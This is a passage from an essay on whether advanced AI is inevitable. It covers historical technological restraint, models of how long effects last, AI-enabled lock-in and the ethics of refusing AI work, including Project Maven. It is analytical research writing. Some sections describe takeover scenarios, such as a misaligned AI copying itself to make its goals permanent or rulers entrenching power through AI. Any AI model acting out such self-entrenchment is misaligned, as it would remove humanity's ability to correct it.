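| Rulers decided against it | Japan's Tokugawa shogunate banned firearms for 250 years |
| Officials fought among themselves | India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles came late |
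| Earlier choices had drawn money and attention elsewhere | Researchers may have taken up neural networks decades late because the available hardware suited other kinds of AI |

Maas's cases of abandonment are even more varied. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. A Soviet committee stopped work on OGAS, an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. In an online comment, Maas put his full list at about 160 candidates, many of which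 still needed checking.

Nuclear weapons are his most impressive example. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Nine states have the weapons today, fewer than most people in the 1950s expected. Restraint limited the number of nuclear powers, but this is no counterexample to Bostrom, because the programmes that succeeded were enough to give the world the capability.

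Maas warns that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember new weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. They also tend to assume that such a technology could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could. *Technologies in Decline* describes a related bias among scholars, who study how technologies rise far more than how they decline.

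He is probably right about this, but his list has the same weakness as Ogburn and Thomas's. His 160 cases of restraint don't show how often people resist a tempting technology, just as their 148 cases of simultaneous invention don't show how often inventions have several inventors. No number of cases could refute the completion conjecture either, because it has no deadline and a defender can always answer that the technology hasn't arrived yet. The cases are more useful as evidence of how long people can hold a technology back, and by what means.

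### Geoengineering and nuclear power

The research group AI Impacts has studied a narrower class of cases, in which someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated and eleven others, including human genetic engineering and airships, that the group considers plausible but has not investigated.

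One of the three is geoengineering, specifically spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), Heninger estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Before 2006, a taboo limited scientists to one or two papers a year on the subject. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 the number was over 50. Outdoor experiments have been harder to carry out than research on paper. Scientists attempted two between 2010 and March 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against each experiment.

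The result is circular, because governments won't use an untested method and opponents of the tests argue that nobody has proved the method safe. But the temptation to use it may have been weak. Heninger estimates that a single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year on net, a tiny fraction of the worldwide benefit. His colleague Rick Korzekwa (2023) notes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that the costs of global warming aren't very high yet, so it isn't surprising that no country has started.

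Some countries turned against nuclear power after using it for years. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) compares four countries. After the 1973 oil crisis, France built enough reactors to supply 70% of its electricity. Italy held a referendum in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and shut all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011. Germany decided on its final phase-out the same year, after the Fukushima accident. The paper cites an estimate that closing half of the German plants added $3.4 billion a year in operating and climate costs and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The avoided waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion a year.

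The United States never decided to stop building nuclear reactors. Its regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. Companies then started almost no new ones for decades. Heninger isn't sure whether opponents of nuclear power intended this or whether regulators had no reason to care about cost. According to the newsletter post *The axis of US decline*, officials in the 1960s planned for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000. The country has fewer than a hundred working reactors today.

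To estimate what the United States gave up, Heninger supposes that nuclear power under better rules would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, the direct saving would be $16 billion a year. Replacing natural gas would save almost nothing directly, though it would still reduce pollution. So cheap gas might have kept American nuclear power small even under friendlier regulators. The restraint has also not proved permanent. *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of AI companies, describes a nuclear revival that almost exclusively serves AI's demand for power.

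### A case that ethics explains

Human challenge trials are the clearest of the three, because ethical objections held back a method known to work. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately expose the volunteers to the disease, so the trial needs fewer people and takes about two months.

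AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) traces the restraint to a series of scandals. At the Willowbrook School in New York, for instance, researchers ran hepatitis challenge trials on mentally disabled children from 1954 to 1971. In 1974 the US Congress responded with a law that created institutional review boards, committees that decide whether research on people is ethical. A board gets the blame for approving a harmful study but little credit for approving a valuable one, and researchers can't appeal its decisions. The boards have still approved dozens of challenge trials for diseases including malaria, influenza and cholera.

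Covid tested this restraint severely. About 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered for challenge trials, and Heninger thinks that either Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by releasing its vaccine two months earlier. Researchers still didn't run the first covid challenge trial until regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

Heninger estimates that a two-month gain would have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000 to 110,000 lives. He gets these figures by spreading the total cost of the pandemic evenly over 25 months. When he instead compares monthly deaths before and after the vaccine, he gets about 20,000 lives saved.

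Even the lower figure may be too high. The estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing a challenge trial by July 2020, when the ordinary trials began. But Heninger also reports that preparation normally takes at least 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight. Even eight months of preparation would have had to start in November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. On those figures, a challenge trial would have saved little or no time unless researchers had skipped some of the preparation. Heninger considers a faster plan in which volunteers would catch the virus directly from sick people, but calls it very speculative.

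People did hold back from one way of testing vaccines for ethical reasons, but they may have given up less than it seems, because another way was available and the vaccines arrived within a year anyway. People who decline to build advanced AI may have no such substitute for it.

### A case that poor performance explains

Maas's list also includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which he says were abandoned because of both risk and cost. The US military worked on them from 1946, hoping for a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. A crash would obviously be dangerous, but the reactor also needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and the weight cancelled much of the advantage of nuclear fuel. An experimental bomber carried a working reactor on dozens of flights in the 1950s, but the reactor never powered the plane. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after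 about 15 years and a billion dollars, saying that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. By then the United States had also begun to deploy missiles that could do the same job. The programme would probably have ended around that time even if nobody had worried about crashes.

Critics of such lists suspect that many of the cases are like this one. Petrol cars may have beaten electric cars because early batteries were heavy and ran down quickly, regardless of how drivers thought about masculinity. Another of Maas's examples is Project West Ford, a US plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The needles went up in 1963 and worked, but communications satellites soon worked better. If most of the cases are of this kind, they mainly show that people give up technologies that disappoint them, which offers little hope of restraining an AI that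 works well.

Maas accepts that some projects ended because people thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He argues that others ended because of treaties, public opinion or real concern about risk, and still others because of political infighting. It's often hard to separate the causes. The feminine image of electric cars, for example, came partly from the technology, since the cars needed no hand crank and suited short trips.

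One way to sort the cases is to ask whether someone else, with the same information, used the technology successfully. Italy gave up nuclear power while neighboring France relied on it, and review boards slowed covid challenge trials although researchers had run such trials for many other diseases. Poor performance can't be the whole explanation in those cases. It may be for the nuclear-powered bomber, which no country ever put into service. However, the cases that pass this test most clearly are those in which somebody did go ahead, so they are the least encouraging for people who want nobody to build a technology at all.

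### What AI shares with these cases

Maas concludes that the history should make people somewhat less pessimistic about restraining AI, but not optimistic. AI lacks several features that seem to have helped restrain earlier technologies. The table combines his observations with those of Heninger and Korzekwa and compares them with AI in 2026.

| What helped restraint in the past | Where it helped | AI in 2026 |
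|---|---|---|
| A long development path with no profitable product on the way | Maas's cases of a single country or institution holding back | Absent: hundreds of millions of people already use AI every week |
| One institution in charge of the technology | OGAS and DARPA's programme | Absent: several companies, in more than one country, are developing it |
| A small research field that a few respected scientists can sway | Geoengineering before 2006 | Absent: the field is large and well funded |
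| Benefits that no single company or country can capture | Geoengineering and, in part, nuclear power | Mostly absent: developers can sell access |
| A regulator with the power to refuse and little to gain from approving | Challenge trials and American reactors | Mostly absent: no government licenses the training of AI as it licenses reactors |
| Public hostility | Nuclear power in Italy and Germany | Partly present, for instance in American opposition to data centres |
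| Large facilities that are hard to hide | Nuclear power | Partly present: data centres are easy to see, but not what they are computing |

Korzekwa thinks the last of these could matter a great deal. If powerful AI needs huge facilities and equipment that inspectors can track, the lessons of nuclear power will apply better than if people can build it with ordinary hardware. Inspectors can tell quite early that someone is building a reactor, but they may not be able to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine.

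He also doubts that preventing use would slow the development of AI as much as it slowed that of nuclear power. Power companies learned to build reactors cheaply by building a lot of them, so every cancelled plant also slowed progress on the next. AI developers may be able to learn most of what they need inside their own laboratories, so a ban on selling advanced AI could have almost no effect on the dangerous part of the work.

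A more serious difference is how much failure people can tolerate. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two nuclear power stations roughly twice as bad as one, so a campaign that stops half of them achieves about half its aim. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, preventing its development in Italy would achieve almost nothing if France built it anyway. By that standard, even the effort to limit nuclear weapons would count as a failure, although there are nine nuclear powers where there might have been thirty. If the danger instead grows with the number of AI systems and what people use them for, partial restraint like that on nuclear weapons would be worth much more.

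Past accidents and abuses could also encourage restraint. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee syphilis study, which abused its research subjects. He isn't sure how far such events cause restraint and how far they just give campaigners a memorable example. Public reaction is also hard to steer. After Chernobyl, much of the public concluded that there should be no reactors at all, though the accident was a good argument for designing them properly.

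### Who benefits from talk of inevitability

Some critics think people call AI inevitable because it suits them. Zachary observes that warnings about AI come mainly from professional risk assessors and from the companies, scientists and engineers who build and sell it. In his view, these warnings build support for further work on AI even as they call for more caution. The AI Now Institute accuses the US government of using the pretence of an AI arms race with China to discard nuclear safety standards from the Cold War.

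The chief executive of an AI company benefits if legislators believe that AI is coming whatever they do, so his saying so is poor evidence. But his interest doesn't make the claim false, and the evidence from simultaneous invention is much older than any AI company, so its strength doesn't depend on whether it is convenient to one. The warnings can also be inconvenient for the people who give them, since they invite regulation.

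Believing that advanced AI is inevitable can help to make it so. An investor who thinks somebody will build it anyway may as well fund the likely winner, and a legislator who thinks the same has less reason to write a law. Zachary gives the example of the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and hinting at German interest in uranium. The letter helped to start the Manhattan Project, which set out to beat Germany to the bomb, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

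Some people who want more technology don't call it inevitable. *The axis of US decline* treats opposition to nuclear power, data centres and AI as a real threat to American prosperity, and insists that decline is a choice. This concern implies that the opposition could succeed. Some AI companies paused parts of their own training in 2026, which shows at least that developers can stop for a while.

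## Whether early choices about AI would have lasting effects

A choice about AI matters for the far future only if its effects outlast the companies and governments that made it. The pauses of 2026 delayed a few companies' work by weeks, and a treaty might delay the whole industry by ten years, but even ten years is negligible on the timescale longtermists care about.

### A benefit that fades

Suppose a choice produces a benefit initially worth v a year, which fades at a constant rate r. After t years, the yearly benefit is v × e^(−rt), and the total over all years is v/r. If r is 1% a year, the total is 100v, and the yearly benefit halves in 69 years. If r is one in a million a year, the total is 1,000,000v, and halving takes about 693,000 years.

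The rate r can also be the yearly chance that some event ends the benefit all at once, in which case v/r is the expected total benefit. The event may undo the change, as when a new government repeals a law. Or the same change may eventually have happened without the early choice, in which case the choice adds no benefit after that point. MacAskill's test of contingency concerns this second possibility.

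Making a law hard to repeal achieves little if it would soon have passed anyway, because r is the sum of the annual chance of repeal and the annual chance that the law would otherwise have passed. A safety law with a 0.1% chance of repeal each year would provide about a thousand years' worth of benefit if it would never otherwise have passed. If the legislature would otherwise have had a 4% chance each year of passing the same law, r is 4.1% and the total is about 24 years' worth.

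Nobody knows how quickly a benefit that might last a million years would fade, and averaging the possible rates gives the wrong expected total. Suppose a benefit is worth v in its first year, and someone is 99% confident that it fades by 1% a year but thinks there is a 1% chance that it fades by only one millionth a year. The average rate is about 0.99%, which suggests a total of 101v. The correct expected total is 0.99 × 100v + 0.01 × 1,000,000v, or 10,099v, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely slower rate.

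### Tarsney's estimate

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney built a fuller model of this kind. He imagines a charity that can spend $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which he values at 10,000 years of healthy life, or on research to prevent human extinction, for instance from a pandemic. If the research prevents extinction, its benefit lasts until a later catastrophe destroys humanity anyway, or until another civilisation would have taken humanity's place. Here r is the yearly chance of either event, starting a thousand years from now.

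Tarsney mostly chooses numbers that count against the research. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours of work available, so spending it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity never leaves the solar system and each year it survives is worth 6 billion years of healthy life, the research adds an expected 0.00012 years of healthy life per year. The total is that figure divided by r, so it exceeds 10,000 years of healthy life only if r is below 0.000000012.

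He also considers a future in which people start to settle other stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people living around each star.

| Assumptions | Highest yearly rate at which the research does more good |
|---|---|
| Humanity stays in the solar system | 0.000000012, or 1 in 83 million |
| The same, but the research is 5,000 times as effective and each future year is worth 100 times as much | 0.006, or 1 in 170 |
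| Humanity settles other stars, with the original pessimistic figures for the research | 0.000135, or 1 in 7,400 |

Space settlement makes the result much more sensitive to the rate r, because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. The research does about 3 times as much good as the health programmes if r is 1 in 10,000, and about 33,000 times as much if r is 1 in 100,000.

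When Tarsney allows for uncertainty about all this, the research is usually worth more than the health programmes. It is worth at least 47 times as much if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of settlement and, given settlement, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million. But the charity would then be betting on a one-in-a-million scenario, and even in that scenario the money would have only a 2-in-100-trillion chance of making a difference. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to worry about decisions that depend on such tiny probabilities. He concludes that the difficulty of predicting long-run effects is a serious problem for longtermism but probably not a fatal one. The worry is smaller for someone who thinks that settlement is likely and that work on AI can noticeably change the odds of survival, but they need evidence for both beliefs.

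### What continuing risk does to the value of survival

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that saving humanity from one danger is worth much less if others keep coming. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% a century, removing this century's risk raises humanity's expected survival from four more centuries to five. If it is 0.1%, the increase is from 999 to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but also shortens the future that humanity can expect afterward.

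Even under more optimistic assumptions, reducing risk may be worth relatively little if the risk is high. Suppose value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 4.5 times as much if it is 20%. Thorstad also considers an action that cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century. If value stays constant and the risk is 20% a century, this action is worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

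The best reply is that the danger may be temporary. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk stays at 20% for a while and then drops. The figures are in centuries of present value.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | 0.1% a century | 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
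| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

So the danger has to end soon, and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united, but China and India each have more than 15% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply either government's stake in survival by less than seven. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas people who expect high risk mostly blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and a hostile superintelligence could probably kill a few colonists on Mars.

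The same reasoning limits the expected benefit of any improvement that depends on human survival, including better laws or values. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, or about 0.22% a year, even an improvement that nobody would ever reverse is worth at most about 450 years of its benefit. At 0.01% a century, the limit rises to a million years.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. His objection is therefore strongest against people who fear AI and expect comparable dangers to follow it. People who think AI will bring lasting safety can answer him, but only if AI can keep a society stable for an extremely long time.

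### How AI could make an outcome permanent

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that early choices about AI could have lasting effects. They think AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define lock-in as the point at which notable uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes, though other features can keep changing.

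MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a government that dominates the world might use AGI to make its constitution last forever. The government would train an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and make all military and police robots obey the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. As the working versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's AI was built to do.

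This plan requires people to give an AI exactly the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. But failure wouldn't rule out lock-in. An AI with the wrong goals could also copy itself and check for changes, so an outcome nobody chose might be just as permanent.

The idea of lock-in has had less scrutiny than its importance deserves. Holden Karnofsky argues that this may be the most important century in history, but he calls lock-in a weak point of his case in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*. He describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it was supported by no in-depth technical report, only some informal notes by Jess Riedel. Riedel later helped to write *AGI and lock-in*, which fills part of that gap. The paper shows what an AGI-based institution could do but leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

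MacAskill thinks somebody would probably try to use AI to entrench their rule, because rulers have often tried to do so with weaker tools. Even a small lead in AI could become decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly. Rulers who had stopped ageing, or who had copied their minds into computers, would never have to hand over power to a successor. They could also design new citizens, mostly digital ones, who sincerely approved of the regime, so the rulers wouldn't need secret police.

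He adds that rulers don't need a permanent plan at the start. A world government secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the chance of failure falls at each stage. If each stage has a 10% chance of failing, the regime has only a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of never failing.

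For the same reason, an institution that exists before AGI could have permanent effects. MacAskill gives the US Constitution as an example. Some of its framers' values have survived for more than two centuries, and he says it seems possible that they would last indefinitely if the United States builds superintelligence first and bases AI-enforced institutions on them.

An influence on AI could become permanent if it lasts until lock-in. Suppose it fades at 5% a year, so that its total benefit would normally equal 20 years at full strength. After 15 years, 47% of the influence would remain. If there is a 10% chance of lock-in at that point, followed by a million years of stability, the expected total is more than 47,000 years at full strength. If the possible lock-in comes after 100 years instead, the total is under 700. An earlier lock-in therefore makes today's choices, good or bad, matter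 much more.

### The case for convergence

However, one can argue that different early choices lead to the same long-run outcome. Electricity and the printing press changed the world enormously, but it's hard to think of anything a far-sighted person could have done early on to change their effects centuries later. People mostly adopted them wherever it paid. If a company chooses a safer but more expensive kind of AI, customers may go to its rivals, and the industry goes back to the cheaper kind unless the safer kind's price falls or a law forces everyone to use it.

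Competition between states could work the same way. If armies run by AI win wars, countries that refuse to use them will either adopt them or lose. The resulting world might last a very long time, whatever people chose in 2026. For an early choice to have a lasting effect, its outcome must last, and the world that would have followed from a different choice must stay different for just as long.

Later generations may also undo or correct what earlier ones did. If people with different starting points would all reach the same good values after enough thought, early mistakes would matter only until people corrected them. *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in MacAskill's series, argues against relying on such convergence. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the best future is a narrow target that humanity may well miss.

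MacAskill's main reply to the historical argument is that the past has been so changeable for reasons that may not last. Rulers die, children don't inherit their parents' values exactly, new inventions upset old regimes, and foreigners invade. AI could remove each of these causes, so society could settle into one lasting state even after a long history of unpredictable change.

The comparison of history to a roulette wheel is fair, but a roulette wheel is built to stop. For history to settle down, most of these sources of change have to end at roughly the same time, and a single strong rival may be enough to keep history changing. MacAskill answers that technology might come to favour defenders so heavily that rivals could coexist forever without conquering each other, especially if each held its own star systems. So far, every period that favoured defenders has ended when somebody invented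 a better way to attack, but he suggests that this could stop once people have invented everything there is to invent.

Tarsney gives a different argument against the idea that nothing can last. He imagines a person with ordinary abilities who knows the exact odds of every outcome of every action. That person could write a book telling the world's leaders how to put civilisation on a better path, and include enough correct predictions to convince them. Tarsney concludes that if people can't improve the far future, it is because of ignorance rather than lack of power. People who want to shape AI still have to act without knowing those odds.

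### Which effects have the best claim to last

Preventing extinction has the best claim to a lasting effect, since only a new civilisation could fill the gap humanity left. Tarsney thinks the chance of a replacement arising is no more than one in a million per year. At that maximum rate, survival would make a difference for about a million years. MacAskill considers a longer period and thinks extinction is less special than people assume. He puts the chance that another species on Earth would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%, provided most other mammals survived, and the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did at around 50%. Together, these estimates leave at most about a 25% chance that this part of the universe stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less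 than it first appears.

An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would leave none behind, at least for a long time. Calling the AI outcome bad in the long run therefore requires judging that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill points out that anyone willing to make that judgement has no obvious reason to refuse to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

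Changes in who holds power usually don't last, because governments fall and empires break up. But if somebody gains control of the world around the time that AI makes lock-in possible, that may be as hard to reverse as extinction. Whether changes in values last depends even more on timing. Tarsney expects them to be less persistent than the effects of avoiding extinction, since later people can reverse them or reach the same values on their own. A shift in public opinion today might disappear within a generation, but the same values might never change if they were written into an AI that enforces the law. MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate that depends heavily on AGI arriving within decades.

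The case for lasting effects is weakest for the choice of technical paradigm. Researchers have strong reasons to drop a method when a better one appears, so efforts to favour safer kinds of AI are unlikely to determine its design permanently. Some early technical choices do persist. Countries still use incompatible plugs and voltages because switching would cost more than it is worth. Neural networks succeeded partly because graphics chips designed for video games suited their calculations, and chipmakers then redesigned the chips to suit neural networks. Efforts to favour a safer kind of AI could still have permanent effects if that kind is in use when an AI first becomes able to seize power, even if engineers replace it twenty years later.

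## Refusing to take part, as a person or as a company

An engineer who fears that AI will end in permanent disaster can refuse to build it without waiting for a law or a treaty. A company can do the same by turning down a contract or deciding not to train a system. Refusing takes effort away from dangerous work and keeps the refuser from being complicit in it. If other people notice, they may take the danger more seriously and find it easier to refuse as well.

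The arguments about effort and example depend on consequences, so they fail if the refusal changes nothing. The argument from complicity still holds in that case. For example, someone asked to drive a getaway car has a good reason to refuse even if the gang has another driver waiting.

### One researcher out of ten thousand

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone who saved nine, so by taking it she saves one extra life a week. By the same reasoning, the effect of refusing a harmful job is the difference between the harm the person would have done and the harm their replacement does.

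But as Todd (2012) pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, the replacement may have to leave another job. If an AI company hires its second choice away from a rival, the rival needs a replacement too. The chain continues until someone comes in from outside the field or an employer leaves a post empty. If people are equally productive wherever they work, the moves within the field cancel out, so the field loses the person who refused and gains the outsider, if there is one.

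Suppose, for illustration, that the field has 10,000 average researchers, that one of them refuses to work in it, and that the outsider at the end of the chain is 70% as productive. The field then loses 0.3 of a researcher, or 0.003% of its effort. If progress is proportional to effort, it loses about 16 minutes of progress each year.

The true figure could be lower, because progress in AI also depends on computing power, which the company can still buy. The figure also depends on the job. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) suggests that training larger models speeds up transformative AI the most, and that building applications on existing models speeds it up much less. If Ord is right, even a much longer delay in itself matters little to the far future.

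### Where the calculation fails

80,000 Hours helped to popularise this way of thinking and later apologised for how it had done so. In its early days it sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that the argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. Someone who takes a very harmful job could therefore still do a lot of harm, even if their true impact is half what it seems.

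When someone turns down a job, the employer often can't find a good substitute. The high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies suggest a shortage of talent, so an extra recruit probably means more work gets done. A job offer is also some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, which is a reason to decline if the work is harmful.

The next table changes the example's assumptions. All the numbers are invented, and the field's total effort before anyone refuses always equals that of 10,000 average researchers.

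| Who refuses | Who replaces them | Progress lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One average researcher | An outsider who is 70% as productive | 16 minutes |
| One average researcher | Nobody | 53 minutes |
| One researcher who is 30 times as productive as the average | An average outsider | 25 hours |
| 1,000 average researchers | 1,000 outsiders who are 70% as productive | 11 days |
| 1,000 average researchers | 400 outsiders who are 70% as productive, because the companies can't find more | 26 days |

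Joint refusals have more effect than the same number of separate ones if they leave no one to replace those who refuse. They are also harder to organise, since everyone who joins has to trust the others not to take the job.

A public refusal could persuade others to refuse, but this alone doesn't add much. If one average researcher's resignation inspired ten others like it, the total loss would still be under three hours a year. Publicity can matter more than that only if it changes what managers, customers or legislators do.

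### Complicity when the outcome stays the same

Most moral theories other than consequentialism don't accept "someone else would have done it" as an excuse. 80,000 Hours explains why with the example of a hitman who is about to shoot someone. It would still be wrong to shoot the victim just before he does.

MacAskill distinguishes reasons that concern the victims from those that concern the worker's own integrity. He illustrates the second kind with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George opposes chemical weapons, and a factory that makes them offers him a job. If he declines, a much keener man will take the job and produce more weapons. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to decline, because the work would violate his deepest commitments.

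MacAskill grants this, but he thinks such reasons have limits. Many people choosing a first career have no deep commitment against the work. Others do have one but are mistaken, because the job would serve the cause that makes them dislike it. Friedrich Engels hated working at his family's capitalist firm, but he did it to support Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

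MacAskill argues that taking a harmful job can be the better choice if nobody ends up worse off than if someone else had taken it, or if the harm is an unintended side effect of a much greater good. His main example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler also deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have.

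That defence covers few people at AI companies, because Schindler deliberately did his official job badly and most AI researchers try to do theirs well. Someone who joined a company to slow it down would have to deceive their colleagues for years, and might come to agree with them. MacAskill lists burnout and corruption by colleagues among the risks of his own proposal, and 80,000 Hours warns that people at AI companies may start to take the dangers less seriously for social reasons, or find the pay too good to leave.

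According to a reply to MacAskill on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their earnings but less responsible for the harm, because they share that responsibility with others. But one person's share of an enormous harm can still be enormous. If 10,000 researchers together caused the deaths of 8 billion people, each researcher's equal share would be 800,000 deaths.

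It is hard to say how far complicity extends. Chip designers, investors and paying subscribers all contribute something to AI, and few people could avoid every link to it. An engineer who believes her work lowers the risk isn't knowingly contributing to a disaster, though she may be culpably wrong. Even where complicity is a decisive reason to stay out, it is not evidence that staying out will make the future better, so a longtermist who refuses for this reason has accepted that some moral reasons don't concern the far future.

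### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from drones, and Google became one of its contractors. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. Almost 4,000 employees signed an internal petition against it, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*, and at least a dozen resigned, according to AI News (2019). Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. It had said the contract was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

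The protest led Google to promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Nolan (2026) writes in *Fortune* that the company became wary of any defence work.

An effect on the Pentagon is much harder to find. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) reports that Google's algorithms went on supporting Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work, which took the algorithms out of use. Apple's purchase had no reported connection to the protest.

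Other companies took over the rest. An April 2018 petition had also asked Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to refuse Maven, but C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* reported only 300 signatures at the time. Microsoft and Amazon reportedly won contracts. Palantir, a data-analysis company whose business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, became the main contractor. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, and the software helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran.

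The refusal may have delayed the project. One member of the Maven team claimed that Google's resistance delayed the use of AI on drone cameras, and that without this delay, ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone during the withdrawal from Kabul would have lived. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. If he is right, the protest had a larger effect than its critics acknowledge, but not the effect the protesters wanted.

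Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance less than seven years after making it. In April 2026, more than 600 employees asked the company to refuse classified military work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google signed a deal for such work the same day, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported. The deal gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

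By then another company, Anthropic, had refused a Pentagon demand. Its model Claude had been the first from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it powered the language features of Maven's software. The Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic objected to those two uses, not to military targeting in general, so its refusal did little for anyone who thinks helping with airstrikes is already complicity.

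Pentagon official Emil Michael, quoted by CSIS, said he couldn't simply switch on other models because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. Anthropic was therefore hard to replace in the short run. But SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply the classified networks, and by early October the Pentagon had said it no longer used Anthropic's products. Michael vowed never again to depend on a single AI supplier, which would make the next refusal less disruptive.

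### Resignations from AI companies

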